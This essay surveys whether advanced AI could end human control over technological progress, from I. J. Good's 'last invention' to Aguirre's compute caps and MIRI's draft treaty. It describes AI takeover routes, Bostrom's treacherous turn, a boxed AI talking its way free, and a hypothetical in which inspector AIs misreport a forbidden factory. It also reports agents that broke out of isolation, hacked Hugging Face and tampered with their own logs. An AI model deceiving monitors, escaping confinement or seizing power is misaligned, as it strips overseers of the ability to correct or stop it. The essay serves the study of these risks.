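# Advanced AI as the Last Invention: Could Humanity Lose Control over Technological Progress?

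## What "last invention" and "control over technological progress" mean

The idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could be humanity's last invention goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

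In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat complains that writers who quote the passage usually cut the condition at the end. Good himself left it out when he repeated the claim in his conclusions. The condition is also odd because it makes control of the machine depend on the machine's own advice, which people much less clever than the machine would have trouble checking. They would already need some control over the machine before they could safely ask for that advice.

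I. J. Good thought that intelligent people kept missing the larger point. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no sense in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since making human brains the usual way was easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost.

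### The terms in use today

Good's "ultraintelligence" is now usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar, a system more capable than large organizations of people. That is arguably the better comparison for inventions, because most modern inventions come from organizations rather than from lone geniuses.

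Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and development that produces their successors. If those successors are better at this work and go on to build their own successors, the feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. If the loop accelerates, the result is an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers now treat it as an open question that depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

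Compute is the hardware and operations used to train and run AI systems. More compute makes these systems more capable, but new chips depend on factories that take years to build. Better software needs no new factories, so a company can use an improved AI system to help develop the next one almost immediately, on chips it already owns. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on an explosion driven by software alone.

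An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Alignment is a stricter condition than Good's docility, which required only that the machine answer one question helpfully.

### Two ways to read Good's sentence

Read literally, the word "need" in Good's sentence means that once machines invent better than people do, nobody has to be an inventor any more. This is the last-invention thesis, and it leaves open who chooses what to invent. Ministers who could never design a fighter aircraft still decide which aircraft to order and when to cancel an order. A government with an obedient superintelligence might similarly direct the development of inventions it could not produce itself.

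But "last invention" can also mean the last one that people get to decide about. After it, the choice of what to develop would pass to the machines, to whoever commanded them, or to no one. That would be a loss of control over technological progress, but the last-invention thesis alone does not imply it. Control could also be lost if the thesis is false, because people could go on doing all the inventing while rivalry between firms and states left nobody able to turn a technology down. Some scholars of technology hold that this has always been the situation.

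Good's own writings contain both ideas. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result would be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled those problems, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes a more comfortable future. Medicine makes giant strides every month and human scientists "might have to take a back seat", but robots still take orders from people, and a single great machine ends up under the control of the United Nations. Good guessed 1978 as the date. In this scenario, people are no longer necessary to science but are still in charge of it, at least formally.

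By 1965 Good was less sure. He reckoned an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much to the world as the economist John Maynard Keynes, "although the sign is uncertain", and he mentioned the possibility that the human race would become redundant. He added that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, on principles he did not presume to guess. If nobody can anticipate those principles, it is hard to make decisions about the technology, and therefore hard to control it. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers.

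Good's last known statement on the subject is in a short autobiography he wrote in 1998, in the third person, to accompany an award from a society of computer engineers. He never published it, but his assistant gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes from it. Good's 1965 paper had opened by stating that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He now suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings." Because his reason concerns competition between the people building the machine and their rivals, it would apply even if someone had worked out how to keep the machine docile.

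Turing had raised the idea of a transfer of control before Good did. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control, though he thought intellectuals would still have work to do in trying to keep up. Vernor Vinge later complained, in *Technological Singularity*, that Good had understood the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. His comparison assumes that greater intelligence brings independence, and alignment researchers disagree about whether it must.

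### What control consists of

Control over technological progress is people's ability, through their institutions, to decide which technologies to develop, when and on what terms, and to revise those decisions. No single body has this control. Different people exercise it through various means, most of them mundane.

Research agencies and investors fund some lines of work and not others. Licensing authorities can keep a drug off the market, or a reactor from starting up, until its maker shows that it is safe enough. Governments use export rules to deny other countries a technology or the equipment for making it, and secrecy to keep the knowledge from nearly everyone. A moratorium pauses a kind of work. In 1974 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the field largely held off until it had agreed on safety rules the following year. Liability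 applies after the harm is done, but a firm that has to pay for the harm its products do has a reason to be careful with the next one.

Human inventors give society another way to control technological progress, one so familiar that lists of policies tend to omit it. An employer can hire inventors away to another project, a colleague can talk them out of something, and a law can forbid them to do it. They can also refuse. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. In July 2026, the Institute for Progress reports, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Such a letter has force partly because the companies still need the people who signed it.

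None of these levers is reliable. For example, Rotblat's colleagues finished the bomb without him. Control over technological progress means being able to change its course and timing enough to matter, even if many attempts fail.

### Why AI is a special case

Most inventions give the levers something new to act on without changing the levers themselves. A new pesticide, for example, is one more product to license. Many inventions have also helped people to invent. Better computer chips, for example, run the software that engineers use to design the next ones. Some observers put today's AI research tools in this class. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes their view that such tools are like a spreadsheet replacing paper, while others see the early stages of the loop that Good described.

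The two views differ in how much of the work the tool takes over. A spreadsheet leaves the inventing to its user, but an AI system that can stand in for a researcher does the inventing itself, and can do a great deal of it. Leading AI developers now employ thousands of people. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, if they cost about as much to run as current systems, one such developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

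Methods of control that depend on researchers would then be much less effective. If a scientist resigned in protest, the company could run another copy of the AI system. If scientists agreed to a moratorium, it would not stop anyone who could do the work without them. Outsiders would also find it harder to learn what a laboratory was doing, because it would have fewer human staff who might tell them.

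Other means of control apply to physical things or to the right to sell a product, and these would survive the change, at least in principle. A regulator can refuse to license a drug whether a human or an AI discovered it, and governments can restrict chips. Chan and colleagues list compliance with regulation among the reasons superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, along with the time that experiments and new supply chains take. If they are right, humans would keep some control because regulation would still slow technological progress.

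These surviving levers may be too slow. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to substitute for human research labour would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. Under those conditions, an agency that takes years to judge a single product would keep its legal powers but might find little use for them. Wiener (1960), who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, had already pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that a machine can remain open to human criticism in theory even when the criticism comes too late to matter.

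### Losing control without dying out, and other distinctions

Simple cases show that the loss of control over an AI system, the loss of control over technological progress, and human extinction can occur separately. Discussions of AI risk often conflate them.

People lose control over an AI system when they can no longer direct, correct or stop it. Wiener's example was a bottle factory with a program to maximize output. By the time the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him. His loss doesn't stop the rest of the world from choosing its technologies as before.

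A more serious case occurred in 2026, when OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without authorization. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. OpenAI lost control of those agents for a time, but funders, regulators and the company itself could still decide what it should build next.

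The classic account of humanity surviving but losing control over technology is Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, a satirical letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. It predicted that machines would come to hold the real supremacy over the world and that man would be to them "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler's humans are probably better off than before, since the machines depend on them and treat them kindly, but they have no say. Many people find something wrong with this future, which suggests that extinction is not the only thing to fear from AI.

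Humanity could lose control over technological progress without losing control over any AI system. If every system obeyed its owner perfectly, but the owners were rival companies and states, none of which dared to stop alone, there might still be no institution that could decide against a dangerous technology. Obedient AI could also lead to extinction, for example by designing a virus for people who wanted to release one.

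Humanity could also lose only some of its control over technology. Chan and colleagues think that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it does so generally. Governments might then be unable to regulate hacking tools but still firmly control reactors and drugs. Or they might still set the terms on which people use a technology but lose control over when it arrives, which is the kind of control that an intelligence explosion most directly threatens. A state or company far ahead of everyone else could also keep control after others had lost it. The loss is total only when it covers every important field and leaves no human institution with an effective say.

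Whether people could regain control is a separate question from how much they lose. Cars had been on the roads for decades before governments required seat belts, and many people died because of the delay, but governments had the power to impose the rule all along. Regaining control requires people who understand the technology well enough to know what to change, and someone with the means to change it. Automated AI research could weaken that understanding first. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the work, they may lose the expertise they would need to find and fix problems.

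Butler proposed a test for whether the loss of control was already final. He called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had begun in earnest. This test is too severe, because Victorian England could not have given up its machines without ruin, yet it could still decide whether to build another railway. People can depend on the technologies they already have and still control the next ones, though dependence makes it harder to change course. The loss becomes irreversible when people can neither refuse the next technology nor regain the means of refusing.

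## The argument that advanced AI would end human control over technology

The argument that advanced AI would end human control over technological progress has six steps. No author states it in exactly this form, and writers have defended different steps.

1. AI systems come to do research better and more cheaply than people.
2. Companies and states that hand their research to AI outcompete those that do not.
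3. People therefore contribute less to invention, and understand less of it.
4. The levers over technology, from funding and licensing to a scientist's refusal, depend on that contribution and understanding.
5. The levers therefore stop working.
6. By the time people notice, the loss is hard to reverse.

Step 1 is roughly the last-invention thesis, and the other steps turn it into a claim about control. The argument depends most on step 4, because without it people could stop inventing and still have the means to control technology.

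None of the six steps involves an AI that disobeys. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) trace the usual worry about losing the future to AI to two assumptions, that AI will become capable enough to make automating most of the economy desirable and that people may not understand these systems well enough to be sure they are aligned. The six-step argument doesn't need the second assumption, so it also covers AI that does what its operators want, but it requires proving more about how institutions work.

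### The strongest versions

Vinge (1993) bluntly defended the step about competition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought that progress towards superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that passing laws against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Governments do sometimes reason this way. Whittlestone and Clarke report that the United States justified not banning autonomous weapons by pointing out that China was unlikely to ban them, though the United States may have had other reasons too.

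Vinge also rejected the idea of keeping a superhuman machine locked up and using only its answers. He asked readers to imagine being confined by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters, and the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would also lead to freedom. He thought strict built-in rules would also fail, because they would make the machine less capable and competitors would prefer one without them.

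Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was more worried about dependence. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) quotes a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, which Joy was disturbed to find persuasive. In the passage, people accept more and more of the machines' decisions because the results are better, until society is too complicated for people to run and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. This happens without people deliberately handing over power or the machines seizing it. The passage supports step 6, the claim that the loss of control is hard to reverse. Joy added that robots, engineered organisms and molecular machines might copy themselves, so that one mistake could multiply beyond anyone's control.

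*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that an AI might prevent people from noticing the problem and correcting it in time. Bostrom argued that a very capable AI could have almost any goal, and that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off. An AI that understood this would cooperate while it was weak, because cooperation served it, and would stop once it was strong enough to win. Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. Good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of how the AI would behave later.

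Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the best defence of the claim that control depends on human contribution. Economies and states serve human needs partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI fills those roles, that need disappears, and only people's formal rights remain to keep economies and states serving them. The systems also affect one another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can lobby a government that no longer depends on workers' taxes. At the end of this process people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase that Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) quote in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*.

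The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes further in *Control Inversion* (2025), arguing that AI will stop giving its users power the way a tool does and will increasingly absorb power itself. He gives the familiar reason that people would be in conflict with something faster and more capable than themselves, and adds that companies and states are racing to build it. His most distinctive claim is that even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be so much faster and more complex than people that controlling it would be either impossible or meaningless.

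### A ban as a test case

Control could fail in four ways, and a hypothetical ban helps to separate them. Suppose engineers learn how to build a factory that mines its own materials and assembles a complete copy of itself without workers. Every major government concludes that nobody could be sure of stopping such factories once they spread, and they agree to ban them. Research agencies cut off funding, licensing authorities refuse permits and customs officers stop shipments of a crucial component. Inspectors visit suspicious sites, and engineers can report violations they see. Cheating is very tempting, because the owner of such a factory could undersell everyone else.

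Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they list what this requires. By that list, governments must be able to adopt and amend the ban. Somebody must detect a forbidden factory, decide that it is one, and shut it down. Enforcement must be able to cope with the various ways of evading the rules. The agencies, companies and AI systems that carry out the ban must not be working against it.

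### Takeover: AI systems override people

In the takeover scenario, AI systems with their own goals resist or override people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales lays out the usual argument for expecting this. Some AI systems would choose their actions to promote a goal and, for the reason Bostrom gave, would seek money, technology and influence. They would be capable, numerous and placed throughout the military and the economy, so they might succeed in taking over if they could coordinate. The argument also requires that their goals leave out respect for human flourishing. Bales takes the possibility seriously but calls the argument far from decisive, and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* adds that an AI choosing rationally would attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success, so even imperfect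 safeguards could deter it.

Solving alignment would prevent humans from losing control in this way, but only if every sufficiently powerful system were aligned. Someone could leave out the safeguards or remove them. According to AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), disabling the safety features of Llama 2, Meta's openly released model, cost about $200 in server fees.

In the test case, the inspectors use AI to read factory records and satellite images. Self-copying factories would provide more resources for almost any goal, so the AI systems that run heavy industry build one in a remote region, and the systems that read the records report it as a cement works. Because inspection has failed, the governments do not know there is a factory to shut down, even though they still want the ban and have the legal power to enforce it.

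If people noticed they were losing control, it might be too late to stop it. An AI with copies on many computers and money to hire people could survive losing any one site. AI Frontiers compares such an AI to an invasive species like the cane toad, which people introduced and then found extremely hard to get rid of. The loss of control would become irreversible once the AI could defend its own hardware and power supply, because it would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

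### Delegation: people hand over the decisions

People could lose control by delegating decisions to AI, without any revolt. Aguirre describes this route in *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a human expert. If a chief executive's competitors use AGI to make faster and better decisions, the executive has to use it too. At first the AI carries out orders. Then it also advises on which orders to give, and its advice is good "over and over again". Eventually the executive's job may consist of clicking "yes, go ahead".

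For advanced AI to end human control over technology, its advice would have to be so good that anyone who ignored it would fall behind, and rivals would have to be unable to agree to hold back. Human approval would also have to become a formality because proper checks took too long. Researchers can test this argument for the AI industry using figures on who still directs research inside AI companies.

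Alignment would not prevent delegation, and might speed it up, because people delegate more to an adviser they trust. An honest AI might correctly advise its client to delegate more to keep up with competitors. But aligned AI could also warn people that they were losing control, or help rivals negotiate a limit that they would all prefer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes giving AI systems the duties of a professional adviser, including loyalty, openness about their actions, and getting informed consent for important decisions. These duties are meant to give people real authority over AI, not just nominal control. But informed consent takes time, so a competitor who skips it will move faster.

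In the test case, the ban remains in force throughout. A manufacturer's AI drafts an application for a factory that can copy 90% of itself. The ministry's AI correctly reports that the factory would lower prices and that a neighbouring country is about to approve a similar one, and the minister approves the application. The next application is for a factory that can copy 95% of itself, and a few years later exempt factories are supplying each other with the missing parts. The minister can still refuse each application but has a good reason to approve it every time, so the power to refuse fails to preserve control.

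Delegation can be reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Delegation becomes irreversible when these are lost. A ministry that still employs engineers can take back the assessment of factories within a few months. If it has had no engineers for twenty years and universities have stopped training them, it would first have to rebuild the profession while relying on the AI to keep the factories running.

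### Outpacing: technology moves faster than institutions

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. During an eight-hour night, 400 hours pass for the staff, or ten working weeks. In *Import AI 435* (2025), Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic describes how the company finds well-meaning ways to "route around" the executive because it cannot keep stopping to wait. Clark found this persuasive, although Anthropic is one of the companies building advanced AI.

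Technological progress could outpace human control even if AI were aligned. An aligned AI would stop if told to, but by the time people realized they should tell it to, it might be too late. For this to happen, AI would have to speed up technology a great deal, which depends on how quickly further advances become harder to find. Experiments, construction and regulation would also have to fail to slow progress to a human pace, and institutions would have to fail to speed up with the help of their own AI.

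Aguirre also makes a more formal argument from W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle of cybernetics. Roughly, a controller needs as many responses as there are ways for things to go wrong. In the simplest case, where no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, a controller with *R* responses to *D* disturbances cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 1,000 disturbances and ten responses, at least 100 outcomes remain possible. A person commanding a superintelligence has very few responses to the very large number of actions it could take. Aguirre compares this person to a fern trying to control General Motors, and writes that the impossibility of control "approaches a mathematical fact".

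This goes further than Ashby's law does. Some responses deal with many disturbances at once. Cutting off a data centre's electricity, for example, stops whatever its computers were doing. A ban also requires less than full control, since it rules out only one kind of outcome. And the controller in Ashby's law can include machines, so governments with loyal AI inspectors would have far more responses than governments without them. The law shows that unaided people could not direct a superintelligence in detail, but it leaves open whether people with trustworthy AI could keep it within limits.

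In the test case, the treaty defines a self-copying factory as a single site that can reproduce itself. Within weeks, AI systems at hundreds of companies have designed networks of small workshops that can copy themselves as a network, although no single workshop can. The body that could amend the definition meets twice a year, and by its next meeting there are workshops on every continent. The power to revise the rules fails here because it is used too late. Regulators have trouble with definitions even at today's speeds. Whittlestone and Clarke expected the European Union to have great difficulty determining which systems were manipulative under its proposed ban on manipulative AI.

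If AI research slowed down or someone paused it, institutions could catch up. But they could not undo the release of anything that had meanwhile become able to spread or maintain itself, which is why self-copying technologies worried Joy so much.

### Capture: a few people command the AI

Solving alignment makes the capture route more dangerous, because a group can use a superintelligence to rule only if it obeys them. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this possibility the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect that once AI automates AI research, even a small lead will grow, because the leader's better systems will improve faster. They expect the leader to then use this advantage to build weapons that can easily disable its opponents. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control its own AI, which Amadori and colleagues identify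 as the main difference from the view that superintelligence will escape everyone's control.

Capture could fail if rivals kept up by stealing the technology or making the same discoveries. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that they might also attack first. A nuclear-armed state that expected a rival to gain unstoppable power would have strong reason to sabotage the project, so an attempt at capture could easily end in war. Amadori and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the winning state would remain stable. Power could also become concentrated without a military victory. Whittlestone and Clarke describe an existing feedback loop in which the largest technology companies have the most data, computing power and talent, so they build the best products and grow larger.

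In the test case, the leading state signs the ban and enforces it strictly against everyone else, then builds the factories for itself. Other governments demand an inspection, are turned away and impose sanctions. The sanctions have little effect because the country's factories already make everything it needs. People still control technological progress in this scenario, probably more tightly than before, but very few of them share in that control.

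Whether this could last depends on how much the rulers need other people. Past rulers have depended on soldiers and officials, who could refuse an order or change sides. Rulers who used AI for these jobs would have less to fear from people refusing orders, and could watch everyone more closely. The Kaczynski passage that Joy quotes also covers this case, in which a tiny elite controls the large machines and no longer needs the masses' work, so their fate depends on its goodwill. Capture would become irreversible if the ruling group could also prevent anyone else from building comparable AI.

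The four routes can combine. *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility that people first give up some of their control voluntarily and the loss then suddenly becomes permanent and coercive. Delegation would put AI systems in the positions from which a takeover is easiest. Competitors who fear that a rival will capture everything have a reason to move fast, which makes outpacing more likely.

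### Does "not needed" mean "not in control"?

The argument is weakest where it moves from people not being needed to people not being in control. Owners and rulers often direct work they could not do themselves, as ministers do when they order fighter aircraft. Harry Truman could not have commanded the United Nations forces in Korea, but in 1951 he dismissed the general who did, Douglas MacArthur. Economists call this a principal-agent relationship, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about it and may want something different. Principals can manage this problem with tools such as audits, pay that depends on results, and the threat of hiring someone else.

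This is also an objection to Aguirre's definition of meaningful human control, which requires that people can understand an AI, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. People can keep control of something they do not understand if they can still override it. Patients, for example, do not understand most of what a surgeon does, but they can still refuse the operation.

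The comparison with owners works when agents are loyal, when someone can check their results, or when the owner can credibly threaten to dismiss them. One of these conditions can make up for weakness in another. For example, a dishonest builder will probably build a sound bridge if an inspector can test it and other builders want the contract. With advanced AI, all three conditions could weaken at once.

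Human experts have many reasons to be loyal that nobody has to engineer. For example, they live in the society they work for and can go to prison. An AI's loyalty would have to come from alignment, which is difficult even to define when the AI knows far more than the people it serves. *Ant-aligned humans* presents a thought experiment in which people serve ants according to the ants' own concepts. In one version, the humans could have found ways to stop a disease from spreading through the colony, but they didn't because they had never tried to learn about the world. Humans who did learn would be better servants, but they would be acting on ideas the ants cannot understand, so the ants could not tell whether they were being served well.

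Company owners can check an expert's work by asking another expert. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* points out that a company is superhuman in breadth, because it combines many specialists, but each specialist's ability is still human. If an AI did work beyond every human's ability, its owners could not get a second opinion from a human who could do the same work. Some results are still much easier to check than to produce. A computer can check every line of a formal proof, and a test flight shows whether a new aircraft can fly. Control over technology often depends on harder questions, such as whether a product will cause harm in thirty years. Simple measurements can mislead. Whittlestone and Clarke give the example of law enforcement AI that makes people report feeling safer by driving down complaints and hiding information about failures.

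Truman's threat was credible because Matthew Ridgway could replace MacArthur and the army obeyed the president. The Merovingian kings of the Franks had no such alternative. They left government to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, whose family also came to command the army. In 751 one of these mayors, Pepin, deposed the last king and took the crown. Someone who dismisses an AI will need another AI to replace it, and perhaps others to carry out the order. If these are copies of the same model, or have learned the same goals, they may not be real alternatives.

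Depending on AI as a whole need not end human control over technology. Owners already depend on engineers as a profession, which is tolerable because engineers compete with one another and rarely act as one. Human control therefore depends largely on whether AI systems would stay as divided. In 2026, 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work in isolation coordinated anyway. This is a bad sign, but one incident does not show that rival companies' systems would do the same.

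The argument therefore requires more than people contributing and understanding less. They must understand too little to tell whether the AI is loyal, to check the results that matter, or to replace it. Such supervision would take far fewer people than inventing does today, and AI could help them. Aguirre replies that relying on AI to supervise AI only raises the same problem again with the supervising AI. In his analogy, a fern persuades a first-grader to look after it, the first-grader leaves instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. The company ends up serving the fern only as far as its managers care about ferns. This reply is convincing if nobody in the chain can check the next person's work, but supervision might succeed if each of them can. Researchers can investigate that with experiments.

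Even if the objection succeeded completely, it would reassure mainly the people who own AI companies or govern states. Most people do neither, and they would lose the influence that comes from being needed. If a few shareholders or officials kept firm control of an AI that did all the inventing, everyone else would have only as much say as laws and elections could still give them.

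## The case for prohibiting superintelligence until it can be controlled

Some people who accept much of this argument conclude that nobody should build superintelligence yet. Building it may be the last decision people make about technology. If waiting proves too cautious, they can still build it later, but they could not undo a loss of control. Aguirre therefore wants humanity as a whole to make this "momentous and irreversible decision" deliberately, with a much better scientific understanding of AI. He objects that companies and states are now making it by default because they are racing each other.

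In October 2025, researchers, public figures and members of the public began signing a Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes these conditions and reports tens of thousands of signatures.

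Control and consent are separate requirements. A company might learn to control a superintelligence perfectly and then build one that most people did not want, which is how the capture route begins. Both requirements are hard to measure, because alignment researchers disagree about what evidence would show that a superintelligence was controllable, and no institution can consent on behalf of the whole world.

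### Aguirre's limits

Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* sets out a detailed plan for such a ban. It focuses on compute because software crosses borders easily, while advanced AI chips are scarce, expensive and made by a handful of firms. Building superintelligence would take an enormous, deliberate effort, so in one sense it is easy not to build it. Aguirre points out that militaries have not raised armies of cloned soldiers, although they probably could. He admits that they chose not to, and that major powers have rarely been stopped from developing something they badly wanted.

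The plan's first step is for developers to report the total compute for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations per second. An operation is roughly a single addition or multiplication performed by a computer. Aguirre's count is unusually broad, covering every computation that could have affected the model's output, going back to the point where a human made a significant change to the material. If a company trains a small model on the answers of a large one, for example, it must also count the training of the large one. Trial models that people examine and discard do not count, so a company could still use as much compute as it liked on experiments.

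Aguirre would then impose two caps. No model's output could depend on more than 10²⁷ operations in total, which was more than any developer had used when he published the essay in March 2025. No AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. By his rough conversion, that is the combined speed of 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which would take about four months to reach the first cap. The speed cap directly addresses the outpacing route by restricting how much a system can think and do while people are still deciding. An international agency could lower both caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could give something close to a proof of safety.

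Aguirre concedes that caps this high would not prevent every dangerous system, so he adds rules for the systems below them. He thinks the worst risks come from AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence. The developer of such a system would face strict liability and would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove negligence. Other companies responsible for the system would share that liability, and executives could face personal penalties, including criminal ones, for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Systems that are weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe would be exempt, as would models that used less than a tenth, or some smaller fraction, of the permitted compute. Aguirre also wants legislation that explicitly allows a judge to halt AI development that endangers the public.

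Strict liability might persuade a company that AGI was too expensive a gamble. It would do little to deter a company that expected either to succeed or to destroy everyone, including anyone who could sue it. Aguirre himself says that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm, and proposes licensing as well. His licensing tiers depend on how many of the three dangerous properties a system has:

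- A system with none of them needs no licence, and a system with one may need an approved safety case before release. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low.
- A developer must register a system with two of the properties before training it, and must obtain independent audits and approval of a safety case before releasing it.
- A system with all three needs permission before training begins. Before release, its developer must guarantee that the risk of major harm is within set limits and that nobody can remove the off switch.
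- Any system above either cap is prohibited until governments agree internationally to lift it.

Aguirre would still encourage what he calls "Tool AI", which includes narrow systems that are far better than people at one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and general assistants that do not act on their own. Developers could also combine components into larger systems whose workings people can follow. The boundary is not very secure. Aguirre notes that greatly improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

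### The draft international agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, proposes a much stricter ban. In its *Summary* (2026) of the proposal, MIRI predicts that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In the full proposal, Scher and colleagues at the institute rely on a weaker premise. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because governments take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

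An earlier attempt, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium that uses principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues describe in more detail what states would have to forbid.

Their agreement would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspectors would check that these runs used only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would have applied to good but not exceptional models of 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

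Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. This threshold fits the training limits fairly well, since by Aguirre's conversion 16 H100s running nonstop would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But they could perform 10²² in a week, so the owner of a legal private cluster could secretly carry out a training run that required approval.

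Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous system. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of them compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Stopping late would also be harder. Until a dangerous system exists, governments need only watch the training of new models. After that, they must also control what people do with copies of the system, which requires much more intrusive surveillance.

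The most unusual part of the agreement is a ban on some research. States would prohibit work that makes general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. Intelligence agencies would look for violations, and inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Automation would make control over these people less effective, and the plan aims to halt development before AI can do the research itself.

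Restrictions would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. Before lifting them, governments might require:

- a field of alignment research that had been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a single development project under global monitoring.

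World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. These suggestions closely match the Statement's demand for scientific consensus, but they have no equivalent to its demand for public support. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Humans would therefore keep control of decisions about AI, but that control would rest mostly with two governments.

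Critics could fairly call this a form of capture. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that if development continues, perhaps one to ten people will control the first aligned superintelligence, with little public oversight. The comparison favours the agreement if superintelligence is close, but if it is impossible or very distant, the world would have accepted the surveillance for nothing.

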